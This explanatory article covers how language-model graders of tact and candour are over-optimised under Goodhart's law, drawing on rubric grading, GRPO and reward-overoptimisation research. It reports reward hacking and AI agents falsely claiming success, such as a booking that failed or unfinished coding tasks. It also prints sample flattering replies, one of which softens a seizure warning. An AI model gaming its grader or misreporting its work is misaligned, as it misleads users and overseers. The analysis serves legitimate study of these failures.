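# Goodhart's law and AI graders of subjective behaviour: how models earn high scores for conduct that users dislike

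## What is an agent grader, and how does Goodhart's law apply to it?

An agent grader is a language model that scores another model's answer or the whole transcript of its work. Some agent graders also use tools, such as web search or a program that runs code. Developers use the scores to compare models and, increasingly, to train them, which makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Goodhart's law, which originated in a 1975 paper by the economist Charles Goodhart on British monetary policy, holds that a statistical measure tends to become unreliable once people use it as a target. The law applies to agent graders because a score only estimates what developers and users want, and training raises that estimate.

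Developers need such graders most for subjective behaviour, meaning conduct such as tact, candour or balance, whose quality is a matter of judgement. A program can compare a sum with the right answer or run code against tests, but it can't check a reply to someone who has just described a plan to leave their job in the same way. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) gives this lack of a checker as the reason training methods that work well in mathematics and coding have been hard to extend to open-ended tasks.

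Human raters could fill the gap, but *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes human annotation as costly, slow and inconsistent between raters. It notes that these limits matter most when scoring has to run continuously during training. In a small training run reported in *Autorubric* (2026), fifty steps on some 320 prompts required scores for about 12,800 answers, each checked against about seven criteria. The grading model cost about $12, whereas people spending two minutes on each answer would have needed more than 400 hours. Anthropic's guide for engineers, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, still treats human judgement as the gold standard, but says its main use alongside model graders is to calibrate them.

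### One training step

Suppose a developer wants an assistant to give candid feedback on users' plans. The target, meaning what the developer and users want from the behaviour, is feedback that helps people make better decisions. To score the feedback, the developer writes a rubric, which is a list of criteria that the grader checks one by one. This rubric has four criteria: the answer names a strength of the plan, names a weakness, is warm, and gives a next step.

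A training step begins with a prompt. A teacher writes that she will leave her school in June and live on private tutoring. She has three pupils, who all came by word of mouth, and savings for four months. The model in training writes several answers to her, eight in the experiments of Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, which use a common training method called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). The grader then takes each answer and each criterion and returns true or false. Zhang and colleagues combine the verdicts into one reward:

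$$r = \frac{\sum_k w_k z_k}{\sum_k \max(w_k, 0)}$$

Here $z_k$ is 1 if the answer meets criterion $k$ and 0 otherwise, and $w_k$ is the weight of that criterion. Criteria that describe faults can have negative weights, so the denominator includes only the positive ones. With four equal weights, each of the teacher's eight answers can score 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. This number is the proxy score, which training raises in place of the target.

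GRPO then compares each answer's score with the others in its group. If two of the eight answers scored 1, four scored 0.75 and two scored 0.5, the average is 0.75. The algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make the top two answers more likely and the bottom two less likely, while the middle four contribute nothing to the update. The update doesn't depend on why an answer scored well, so one that scored 1 because the grader misread it is reinforced as strongly as one that scored 1 because it was useful. The next step repeats the whole process with new prompts.

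Training uses only the differences in score within a group of answers, so the model learns nothing from a group in which every answer gets the same score. Coarse verdicts make such ties common. When Zhang and colleagues replaced true-or-false verdicts with ratings from 0 to 10, ties became rarer in all eight of their settings, and the trained models did better on average in 10 of 16 comparisons. Yet the ratings were not consistently more accurate. A grader can apparently be more useful for training without being right more often. Finer scores presumably add both correct and mistaken differences between answers, and the model is trained on both.

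To find out whether a trained model had improved, Zhang and colleagues scored it with a larger model that they used only for evaluation. A reference judge (papers often say "gold") is a stronger or independent judge, human or model, that developers keep out of training. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) likewise used a large scoring model in place of human raters, and trained smaller models on its preferences to supply the training scores. A reference judge still only estimates the target, and it will miss errors that come from any preference it shares with the grader, so comparison with people remains more informative. According to *Graders*, a page in OpenAI's developer documentation, a model that has hacked its grader scores highly with the model grader and poorly with human experts. Reward hacking here means raising the proxy score in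 ways that do not serve the target, whether or not the model intends it.

Developers can optimize for a grader's score without training the model. In best-of-n sampling, they generate n answers and keep the one with the highest score; Gao and colleagues took n as high as 60,000. A team that rewrites its assistant's instructions until the evaluation score goes up is doing something similar by hand. Anthropic lists this as a benefit of evaluations, because they let a team tune its prompts for a new model in days.

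### Kinds of grader, and what tools can reach

The simplest grader gives the whole answer a single score. In OpenAI's version, which the company is phasing out, the developer picks a grading model, writes its instructions and sets a score range, and the resulting score is the reward. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* cites studies in which graders of this kind agree reasonably well with human preferences. However, a developer who sees a score of 0.8 cannot tell why the grader gave it.

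A rubric grader splits the judgement into parts that a developer can inspect. The rubrics in *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), which cover medical and scientific questions, have 7 to 20 items per prompt, with labels that run from "Essential" to "Pitfall". Expert-written rubrics were scarce, so language models wrote these from reference answers as well as grading with them. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses a program for every criterion that can be checked against a known value, and a language model only for the rest. All four criteria for the teacher's feedback would need a language model.

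An investigating grader looks for evidence before it decides. You et al. require that at least one of its steps obtain evidence, verify something specific or reassess a judgement in light of another check, and that the result affect the verdict. This helps when the evidence lies outside the text. For example, if a support assistant writes that it has issued a refund, a grader with access to the database can check whether the refund exists. You et al. reviewed 34 tool-using graders by hand and found that the most common tools were code execution and search.

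How much tools help depends on what the grader lacks without them. In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025) gave graders a web-based fact checker and asked them to choose between two long factual answers, one of which contained planted errors. A GPT-4o grader with a bare prompt picked the sound answer 63% of the time without the tool and 81% with it. With a more elaborate prompt, it scored 78% without the tool and only two points more with it. Gains on code were also clear, but those on mathematics were mixed. A comparison by You and colleagues, using benchmarks of paired answers, found that graders that run checks were not consistently better than those that don't. On one benchmark, JudgeBench, the best grader that ran checks scored 66.7% and the best without them scored 67.7%, although fixed pairs of answers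 are a poor test of a grader's ability to find things out.

Tact is harder to check with tools. The system of Findeis et al. uses the plain grader when no tool applies, as would be the case for an answer whose only fault is its tone. Similarly, in Anthropic's example of a support conversation, a database check determines whether the ticket is resolved, while a language model with a rubric judges whether the tone was appropriate. For the teacher, a tool could look up when the exams end or calculate when her savings run out, but it could not observe whether she understood the risk or whether the kindness of the answer obscured it. You et al. list graders that simulate a user over several turns and track the simulated emotions, but a model generates those reactions, so they are another opinion about tact rather than an observation of it.

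### Two answers with the same score

Here is one answer that the model in training might give the teacher:

> Three families found you by word of mouth, which is good evidence that you teach well. The idea is sound, but I worry about the timing. Exams are over by June, most parents won't look for a tutor again until autumn, and your savings run out in October. Could you ask the school about working three days a week from September, and give notice once you have ten pupils?

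And here is another:

> Your passion for teaching really shines through, and that will take you far! One thing to bear in mind is that self-employment can be unpredictable. It's completely natural to feel nervous about a big change, and you should be proud of yourself for taking the leap. A great next step would be to write a short business plan.

Both answers name a strength and a weakness, are warm, and give a next step, so both score 1. But the second is of almost no use to her. She certainly knew about the weakness it names, and with a word or two changed, the answer would suit someone who wanted to open a bakery.

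The grader applied the rubric correctly. The problem is the gap between the four criteria and the target. A grader that read the rubric better, or one with a search engine, would give the same two scores. The update makes both answers more likely. The generic one is probably easier for the model to produce, since it doesn't have to account for exam dates or savings and fits nearly any plan, so it should turn up often among the eight.

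### Goodhart's law and its four variants

Goodhart's own wording was that any statistical regularity which people have observed "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The better-known version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", is later; Lambert, in *Lecture 9*, of a course on training language models, credits it to Keith Hoskin in 1996. (Hoskin's "target" is the measure itself once people aim at it, so for a grader it corresponds to the proxy score.)

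Over-optimisation is training past the point where a higher proxy score still means better behaviour. Lambert distinguishes it from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but badly on new ones. An over-optimised model earns higher scores on new prompts too, but those scores no longer reflect what users want. Testing it on new prompts with the same grader therefore won't reveal the problem. Lambert recounts that the training run behind the flattering GPT-4o update, which OpenAI withdrew in April 2025, looked good on the company's own metrics.

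Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways in which a measure can diverge from a goal when the measure is optimised. In the mildest, the regressional form, the measure equals the goal plus some random error, so selecting for a high measure also selects for a favourable error. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Height helps, but the tallest candidate is seldom the best player. Similarly, the answer a grader scores highest in a group of eight is on average somewhat worse than its score suggests. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this effect as unavoidable for any inexact measure, but it need not do much harm. Gao and colleagues show that with well-behaved errors, true quality keeps rising with the score, but more slowly, so an actual decline needs a different cause.

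Gao and colleagues think the most likely cause is the extremal variant of Goodhart's law, in which selection pushes into a region where the old relationship no longer holds. A grader that has only seen examples in which longer answers were better may keep rewarding length well after it has stopped helping. They had seen this in other experiments, where trained models wrote very long answers to questions that called for short ones.

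Causal failures occur when someone raises the measure but the goal does not follow, because the two were linked through something else. For example, informative answers tend to be long, but padding an answer does not make it more informative. In the teacher's feedback, a suggested next step is a fair sign of thought when a person writes it, because a friend who has thought hard about a plan will usually have one to suggest. Training that rewards next steps directly can produce these suggestions without any careful thought about the plan.

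The adversarial variant requires a second agent that has its own goals and acts on the measure knowing that others rely on it. Manheim and Garrabrant cite the story of the colonial bounty on cobras in India, which led people to breed cobras. For a grader, the second agent would be the model in training, if it worked out what the grader rewards and wrote for that. The generic answer to the teacher can spread without such an agent, through ordinary training updates. In 2022 Gao and colleagues set the adversarial case aside because the models of the time were not capable enough. OpenAI has since begun to measure reward-seeking, its term for models pursuing what their grader rewards instead of what their designers intended.

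## Why is a subtle behaviour hard to specify for cases the grader's authors did not foresee?

The four criteria for feedback on a plan (a strength, a weakness, warmth and a next step) suit someone like the teacher, whose plan has promise but also a flaw she may have missed. The rubric's author presumably had such a person in mind. Other users will have a plan that is already sound, be in the middle of a crisis, or have a plan that could get them hurt. The criteria are unsuitable for each of these users for a different reason.

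### Criteria nobody wrote down

A joiner writes that she is taking a year's unpaid leave to train as a furniture restorer. She has a place on the course, savings for two years and a letter from her employer that guarantees her job. She asks whether she has missed anything, and as far as her message shows, she hasn't. The best answer tells her so warmly, names a strength and perhaps suggests that she confirm the start date, but it scores 0.75 because it names no weakness. An answer that adds an invented worry about "losing career momentum" scores 1, so training favours it.

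The developer wanted the assistant to name only real weaknesses, but never wrote that down because every user they imagined had a plan with a real weakness. Changing the criterion to "Names a weakness, if there is one" would fix the wording, but the grader would then have to decide whether the joiner's plan has a weakness, which is what she asked the assistant.

Different graders can fill gaps in a specification differently. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026), the training score came from a grader whose prompt described in one sentence what the user wanted to hear. The prompt left open details such as the user's taste in style or tolerance for clichés. When a small Llama model and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the same answers this way, their rankings had a Kendall's τ of 0.438 (1 means identical rankings and about 0 means unrelated ones). For a more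 concrete score, Claude and GPT-4.1 mini had a τ of 0.745. However, GPT-4.1 mini is probably a better grader than the small Llama, so the vague prompt may not account for the whole difference.

*Emergent Misalignment Needs a Reproducible Judge* describes a similar problem with a grader prompt that asks how well an answer fits "human values". Three models graded 400 answers to open-ended questions, all generated by a model that other researchers had fine-tuned on risky financial advice. GPT-4o rated 9.85% of the answers as misaligned, GPT-OSS 5.75% and Llama 3.1 8B 0.50%. The graders may disagree less than these figures suggest, because a fixed cut-off can turn small differences in score into large differences in rate. A researcher who used only one grader would not have seen that they disagreed.

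The post recommends a separate rubric for each question. For a question about what the model would do as ruler of the world, it suggests looking for coercion, suppression of dissent and similar faults. This works for a fixed list of test questions, but with real users, a language model would in practice have to write a rubric for every new message. The joiner is then safe only if the model that writes her rubric identifies her plan as sound.

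### Criteria whose weight depends on the user

A man writes that his bookshop closed last week after nine years. He had meant to open a smaller one in the spring, but he can't stop crying and doesn't know what to do about the plan. One answer says that nine years is a long time to keep a bookshop alive and asks how he is coping. The grader gives it 0.5 because it is warm and names a strength. Another answer says the same things, then points out that the new shop would face the same rents and suggests that he draft a budget by Friday. The grader gives it 1, although most people in his position would find the budget suggestion intrusive.

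Here the grader got every verdict right, and the error comes from the weights. Suppose that for the bookseller the weakness had a weight of 0 and the next step a weight of −1, while the other two criteria kept a weight of 1. The first answer would then score 2/2 = 1 and the second (1 + 1 − 1)/2 = 0.5, which reverses their order. But no single set of weights works for both the bookseller and the teacher, because the weights for the weakness and the next step must add up to less than zero to put his two answers in the right order, and to more than zero to put her useful answer above one that only encourages her.

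A developer could instead ask the grader for an overall verdict and let it decide what matters for each user. The verdict then depends on the grader's own priorities. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to separate graders' priorities from their perceptions. They had 21 language models compare 50,013 pairs of answers, both overall and on 87 attributes such as clarity and specificity. When two models preferred different answers, they still agreed 85.9% of the time about which answer had more of a given attribute (83.6% if two models strongly affected by answer order are included). In one case, 19 models split 8 to 11 over two home workout plans. All 19 found the same plan more specific, and all 18 that gave a consistent verdict on insight found the other plan more insightful. On 21 disputed cases, seven human raters also agreed more often about the attributes (92.8%) than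 about which answer was better (57.6%).

Much of the disagreement seems to come from weighting. The overall choices of the model Gemma-3-27B, for example, followed empathy more closely than correctness. Cao and colleagues then kept the models' verdicts on attributes fixed and fitted new weights to each dataset's reference labels. Agreement with the labels on unseen pairs rose from 66.48% to 71.97%, and all 21 models improved. This would help a developer whose grader weights attributes wrongly on average. It wouldn't help the bookseller much, because each dataset gets one set of weights, and he and the teacher could easily be in the same dataset. The right weights also differed between datasets, with wordier answers tending to win in one and lose in another.

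Agreement was also weaker than the high average on some very important attributes. When two models preferred different answers, they agreed on which was more factually accurate only 64.2% of the time, compared with about 50% by chance. Even when models agree on an attribute, they can all be wrong about it.

### Criteria the grader misreads

Suppose the developer adds a fifth criterion, that the answer warns of any serious danger. A man with epilepsy writes that he will stop taking his tablets for a two-week driving holiday, because they make him drowsy. Stopping such medicine suddenly can bring on seizures, and he would be at the wheel. The model in training might answer:

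> How lovely that you want to be fully present for your family on this trip! You know your own body best. Some people do notice changes when they stop a medicine suddenly, so it might be nice to have a quick chat with your pharmacist before you pack.

The answer mentions the danger, in a way, so a grader that looks for a mention may well return true. But the man could easily take the answer as permission. The developer wanted him to understand the danger, and the grader checked only whether the text mentioned it. The friendly tone, which earns a separate mark, also makes the warning easy to miss.

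Ordinary features of style can be enough to explain a verdict like this, even if the grader has no political leaning or preference for its own model family. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, gave five models pairs of answers that an unbiased grader should call a tie. Some pairs presented the same content once in markdown, with features such as headings and bullet points, and once in plain prose. In others, one answer was about 2.8 times as long as the other but no better. Each score below is the share of pairs in which the grader preferred the markdown or longer answer, minus the share in which it preferred the other answer.

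| Grader | Markdown over plain prose | Longer over shorter |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

Formatting helps some readers, so a preference for it is not necessarily a mistake. But two people who rated 30 of the markdown pairs chose markdown only 57% of the time on average, while four of the five models chose it in 73% to 97% of the same pairs. Not every model preferred longer answers. Claude Sonnet 4 leaned slightly towards shorter ones, with a score of −0.12, or a net difference of six out of 50 pairs. When the shorter answer was incomplete, all five models chose the complete one at least 88% of the time. The samples are small and the models are no longer current, but the results suggest that a developer who changes graders may also change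 which stylistic habit training rewards.

Fluency and a confident tone are harder to isolate, because rewriting an answer to sound less confident usually changes what it claims. Tasks with a checkable outcome avoid this problem, since researchers can count how often a grader passes a failure that reads like a success. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (Quinn, Dylan and colleagues, 2026) used τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks in which a program inspects the database at the end. One small model, Qwen2.5-7B, carried out the tasks and graded the transcripts without access to the database check. It graded with three prompts: one with a generic rubric, one with the generic rubric plus four labelled examples, and one with a rubric that a model had revised repeatedly after seeing transcripts the grader had misjudged and their true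 outcomes.

Of the 62 test runs, 52 had failed. The grader passed 9 of these failures with the generic rubric, 6 with the revised one and 17 with the examples. It therefore made this error a third less often with the revised rubric than with the generic one, though Quinn and colleagues describe the reduction as about half. The difference in overall accuracy between the two rubrics was not statistically significant (p = 0.248). With either rubric, the grader recognised only 2 of the 10 successful runs, and a program that failed every run would have been right more often. Because the grader was so weak, the rate of 9 in 52 is a poor guide to what a current frontier model would do.

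The two rubrics led to different verdicts on only three runs, all of them failed airline tasks. In all three, the agent confidently reported something that had not happened. In one, the booking tool returned an error because the payment did not add up, and the agent told the customer that the booking had gone through. The grader passed all three runs with the generic rubric, scoring them between 0.85 and 0.90, but failed them with the revised rubric, which required the agent to actually fulfil the request. Length does not seem to explain the passes, because the grader passed none of the 17 longest failed runs with either rubric.

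### New prompts and new answers

An out-of-distribution case is a prompt or answer unlike those developers used to write and check the grader. The joiner, the bookseller and the man with epilepsy all send such prompts, although none of them is especially unusual. *Broadening the training set for alignment* points out that, for trained networks in general, it matters how far a case lies outside the familiar range and in which respect. A network that has learned to recognise forks with three to five tines will probably get a two-tined fork wrong, even if its material and the lighting are familiar. The bookseller's message is like the teacher's in length and topic but differs in the one respect that changes what he needs, so a developer checking whether the test prompts resemble real ones could easily conclude that they cover his message.

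Developers can find new prompts by reading what users write. New answers are harder to collect in advance, because training produces them and the model that will write them does not exist yet. This limits what developers can learn from the usual check, in which they compare the grader with people on a sample of the untrained model's answers. The agreement they measure is an average:

$$A(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,a(y)$$

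Here $\pi(y)$ is how often the model $\pi$ writes answers of kind $y$, and $a(y)$ is how often the grader and people agree about them. Training shifts $\pi$ towards answers the grader scores highly.

Suppose that one in a thousand of the untrained model's answers contains a softened warning, and that the grader misjudges every one of them. A sample of 40 answers has about a 4% chance of containing even one. A larger sample would contain some, but they would lower agreement by only a tenth of a percentage point, and the grader would still look excellent. If training then makes softened warnings as common as one answer in two, the same grader is wrong at least half the time. The original agreement figure was accurate for the original model, but it gives no information about kinds of answer that model never wrote.

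*Eat Your Precision* (2026) chose the grader for its training runs by testing five candidates on 40 of the untrained model's answers to medical prompts. It compared their grades with a majority vote of GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5. This is a sensible way to find out which candidate grades early answers best, but the ranking could change as training changes the answers.

It helps to compare a grader with people on a wider sample of work. For *CogEvol* (2026), whose models generate pages for learners, people rated 128 pages, from the weak work of a small untrained model to the strong work of a large one. On a scale from 0 to 1, the grader's scores averaged 0.54 and the people's averaged 0.25. If the grader overscored every page by the same amount, training that compares answers within a group, as GRPO does, would be unaffected, and the project had chosen the grader's prompt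 by how closely its ranking of pages matched people's. But the project also used the score as its benchmark, and anyone who took 0.54 at face value would think the pages about twice as good as people found them.

A grader can become less accurate as training changes the answers it sees, though this does not always happen. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), the grader gave a probability that each answer was correct, and the researchers recorded whether each of the 25,600 answers in every training run was in fact correct. The grader's probabilities were off by about 7 percentage points on average, against 14 for a more conventional grader built on the same model, and its average score never rose above the real accuracy of the model being trained. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), however, accuracy levelled off and, much later, collapsed while the score kept rising.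 The model's written reasoning also became formulaic and lost touch with the task. A check of the grader at the start could not have included those answers. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, also found that a grader's agreement with a stronger expert model falls during training. The first two projects could compare the score with an answer key throughout training, but no such key exists for tact.

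### Errors that people and models both miss

People could check the grader's verdicts on later answers too, but *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that human checking would not be enough for some tasks. The paper is about the proposal to have AI agents take over alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems behave as intended. It distinguishes crisp tasks, which have clear criteria on which experts agree, from fuzzy tasks, which don't. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise. For example, anyone can tell whether a photograph has a bus in it, even if they can't define what a bus looks like. The paper's concern is with fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed, so that different reviewers tend to make the same mistake.

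If developers train an agent on human approval for such a task, they remove the errors that reviewers notice and leave the ones that reviewers don't. Some of the remaining errors will be unlike human errors, so reviewers' experience with colleagues will be of limited use in finding them. Other agents can't be relied on to find them either, because agents that share weights, training data and training methods tend to make the same mistakes. In most fields, later experiments would eventually expose the errors, but a mistaken safety assessment could lead a developer to release a dangerous system before anyone finds the mistake. This can happen even if no agent intends harm.

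This is mainly an argument, not a measurement. Bowkis and colleagues cite rates of misbehaviour, such as GPT-5.5 falsely claiming to have finished impossible coding tasks in 29% of samples, but these rates include only errors that somebody caught. A 2024 study by Wen and colleagues, summarised in *The Policy Cliff* (2025), gives better evidence for the step about human approval. After the model was trained on a score learned from human preferences, people thought it performed substantially better, but its actual correctness stayed flat or fell.

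How much of this applies to tact or candour is a matter of judgement. Bowkis and colleagues count writing among the fuzzy tasks that are easy to supervise, and tone is probably similar, since a reader can usually tell at once that a reply is condescending. Candour seems harder to supervise. The teacher may well prefer the flattering version of the feedback on the day she reads it, and she won't find out whether the feedback she got was candid enough until October, when her savings run out. Her case is more hopeful than a safety assessment in one way, because a developer can correct an assistant after release, provided that someone connects her trouble in October with an answer she got in the spring.

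The usual reply is that judging is easier than producing. *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* claims that evaluating alignment research is "a lot easier" than generating it, and proposes that people focus on evaluation while machines do most of the generating. This is partly true. Most people who can follow a proof could not have found it, and in the three airline runs, the small model that had accepted the false accounts rejected them once its rubric pointed it to the right evidence. *Can we safely automate alignment research* is similarly optimistic about experimental work, which people have a good record of evaluating, but less optimistic about conceptual work, where the only test may be that "humans think about it".

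Feedback on a plan has the same difficulty. A proof is easier to check than to find because each step can be checked separately, but to check the assistant's judgement of the joiner's plan, the grader has to judge the plan itself. It has the same message the assistant had, and less information than the joiner has. A grader also needs to do more than tell bad answers from acceptable ones, because both of the teacher's answers would pass.

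The reply also tends to rely on experience with ordinary answers, which nobody selected for their ability to pass. A reviewer might catch nine out of ten bad answers from the untrained model. If training on that reviewer's verdicts then removes the kinds of bad answer the reviewer catches, the reviewer will miss almost all of the bad answers that remain.

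## How does training turn a small grading error into a large one?

Best-of-n sampling and GRPO both favour the answers with the highest scores, and the grader has, on average, overrated those answers. The amount of harm depends on the kind of errors the grader makes.

### Errors that are pure chance

Suppose an answer's score $s$ is its quality $q$ plus an error $e$. Quality and error are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A developer samples 16 answers and keeps the one with the highest score.

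The scores have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. The largest of 16 draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the chosen answer scores about 2.50. To find how much of that is quality, Gao and colleagues use a standard identity:

$$\mathbb{E}[q \mid s] = s \cdot \frac{\mathrm{Var}(q)}{\mathrm{Var}(q) + \mathrm{Var}(e)}$$

The two variances are equal here, so the chosen answer has an average quality of about 1.25, and the grader overrates it by the same amount. A perfect grader would have chosen an answer with an average quality of 1.77. The developer therefore loses about 30% of the possible gain to grading errors, and the score shows a gain twice as large as the real one.

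With 1,000 answers instead of 16, the chosen answer scores about 4.58 and has a quality of about 2.29. The grader now overrates it by 2.29, although its accuracy on a typical answer hasn't changed. But quality has risen too, and with independent, normally distributed errors, more selection never makes the answers worse. Quality can decline if the errors are related to quality, or if they are independent of it but occasionally enormous.

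### Errors that grow with the score

Suppose the rubric for feedback on a plan has ten criteria, and the grader gives one point for each criterion the answer covers. Users want several of the criteria covered, but each one makes the answer longer and harder to use. If an answer covers $c$ criteria, let its value to the user be $c - 0.1c^2$.

| Criteria covered | Score | Value to the user | Score minus value |
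|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.1 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

The value peaks at five criteria. At ten, the teacher who plans to live on tutoring gets a long answer that covers insurance, tax, marketing and more, and she may never reach the part about her savings.

A developer who watches the score during training can't tell from it when the user's value peaks, because the score climbs at the same rate before and after. Going from four criteria to five adds one point to the score and raises the user's value by 0.1, while going from five to six adds another point but lowers the user's value by 0.1.

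Checking the grader against people before training would not help if the untrained model's answers cover only one to four criteria, because the grader ranks those answers exactly as users would. It ranks answers that cover five or more in exactly the reverse of users' order. When a GRPO group contains answers that cover five, six and seven criteria, the update favours the one that covers seven, which users would rank last.

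### The measured curves

In 2022 Gao and colleagues measured a similar rise and fall with models from the GPT-3 family. Their reference judge was a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which is a model trained to output a score. The graders had 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and most learned from 90,000 of the reference judge's comparisons.

They used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how far optimization had moved a model from its starting point. It is calculated by dividing the trained model's probability of writing an answer by the starting model's, taking the logarithm, and averaging over the answers the trained model writes. It is zero if the model hasn't changed. For best-of-n sampling it equals $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which is about 1.8 for 16 answers and 10 for 60,000.

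Gao and colleagues wrote $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence. The reference score, relative to the starting model, closely followed these curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d) \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

RL is reinforcement learning, which includes GRPO, though Gao and colleagues used an older algorithm. The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the grader and differ between the two curves. The best-of-n curve has the same form as the user's value in the rubric example, where $a = 1$ and $b = 0.1$. It peaks at $d = a/2b$, where the gain is $a^2/4b$, and the gain falls back to zero at $d = a/b$. The RL curve peaks at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$ and falls more gradually.

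Gao and colleagues found these formulas by trying several, and the one for reinforcement learning can't be right near the start, where its slope is infinite. But they chose the best-of-n formula using samples of up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

They attribute most of $b$ to answers unlike those the grader learned from, so retraining the grader on newer answers should help. Larger graders had a smaller $b$. Training a larger model did not increase over-optimisation. Models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at nearly the same KL divergence.

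One riddle from their experiments shows how selection changes a single answer. The model was asked what is full of holes but still holds water. Out of 10 answers, the grader scored "A sponge" highest. Out of 100, the top answer was a sentence about a tornado. The grader's score rose from 0.23 to 0.90, while the reference judge's score fell from 0.48 to −0.34. Out of 30,000, the grader's top answer was a description of a pothole, which the reference judge scored at 0.55, slightly above the sponge. Single questions don't follow the average curve, and the reference judge is itself a doubtful guide in this case.

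Later work supports the general shape of the curve more than the exact formulas. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement-learning curve to methods that train on preferences without a separate grader, using GPT-4's judgments as the reference. The curve fitted well, but a quadratic in $d$ fitted about as well.

A decline is also not inevitable. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, describe four ways quality can change under best-of-n as n grows: it can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. A steady rise is therefore possible, and the chance errors in the best-of-16 calculation produce one, although the paper calls the rise and fall inevitable.

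How far a developer can safely go also depends on how much the grader has learned. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, study graders that learn from $M$ comparisons between answers. In their model, quality is normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the average gain in quality at a KL divergence of $K$ cannot exceed:

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

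Here $p$ is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, moving the model further cannot raise the ceiling, because the comparisons contain no more information about which answers are good. Leaving $p$ and the constants aside, increasing the number of comparisons from 3,000 to 300,000 raises the ceiling by only about a quarter.

Aouad and colleagues tested the predicted scaling with a 70-billion-parameter reference judge and graders of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. It explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the gains. The formula doesn't apply directly to an agent grader that works from written instructions, because such a grader has no $M$. But its scores presumably also contain a limited amount of information about tact or candour, and training can continue long after the model has used up that information.

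### Heavy-tailed errors and the KL penalty

Developers often subtract a multiple of the KL divergence from the score during training, to keep the model's answers close to the kind the grader can judge. In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, this penalty worked like stopping training early. At a given divergence, the reference score was about the same with or without the penalty, though they warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

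Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that the penalty can fail completely for some kinds of error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if extreme values become rarer more slowly than under any exponential curve. If the starting model's scores are heavy-tailed, a model can have an arbitrarily high average score with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the starting model.

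Suppose that the starting model's answers score above $t$ with probability $1/t^3$, so that one in a billion scores above 1,000. Another model writes such answers one time in a hundred and otherwise behaves like the first. Its average score is more than 10 points higher, but its KL divergence from the starting model is only about 0.15. A model that instead writes an answer scoring above a million once in 100,000 times also gains more than 10 points, with a divergence of only about 0.0003. If the starting model's scores followed a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, a gain of 10 points would require a divergence of at least 50.

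In the heavy-tailed example, users would notice almost no change, because at least 99% of the answers are unchanged. Kwa and colleagues show that if quality is light-tailed (extreme quality is rare enough), average quality approaches the starting model's as the divergence goes to zero, however high the score. Simply selecting answers that score above a threshold can fail too. If errors are independent of quality and have much heavier tails, a very high score is almost always due to an extreme error, so the average quality of the selected answers approaches the starting model's as the threshold rises.

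The theorem about the penalty shows only that models with a high score and a tiny divergence exist, not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think training would more likely raise the score and the divergence together. The theorem also requires scores with no effective upper limit, so it doesn't apply to most agent graders, which use rubric scores between 0 and 1. Kwa and colleagues also examined two reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, and found mostly light tails. A direct search for text with extreme scores found only small gains.

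Kwa and colleagues found that when errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, quality can rise without limit as the developer loosens the penalty. Yet Gao and colleagues saw quality fall, even though their reward models may well have been light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues think this probably happened because the errors were not independent of quality. The rubric example has the same problem. Its score can never exceed 10, but the extra criteria that raise the score also make the answer worse.

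Selecting for higher and higher scores can eventually stop improving quality even when the grader is right on average at every level of quality. Kwa and colleagues imagine a grader that scores very good and very bad answers exactly. On ordinary answers, those within one standard deviation of the average, its errors average zero but have a standard deviation of 2. An answer that scores 5 is then thousands of times more likely to be an ordinary one that the grader overrated than an excellent one.

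A KL penalty also can't help when a good answer and a poor one get the same score, as the teacher's two answers did. Under the penalty, the optimal model's probability of writing each answer is the starting model's probability multiplied by a factor that depends only on the answer's score. If the starting model was nine times as likely to write the generic answer as the specific one, the optimal model will be too.

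### How much disagreement is enough

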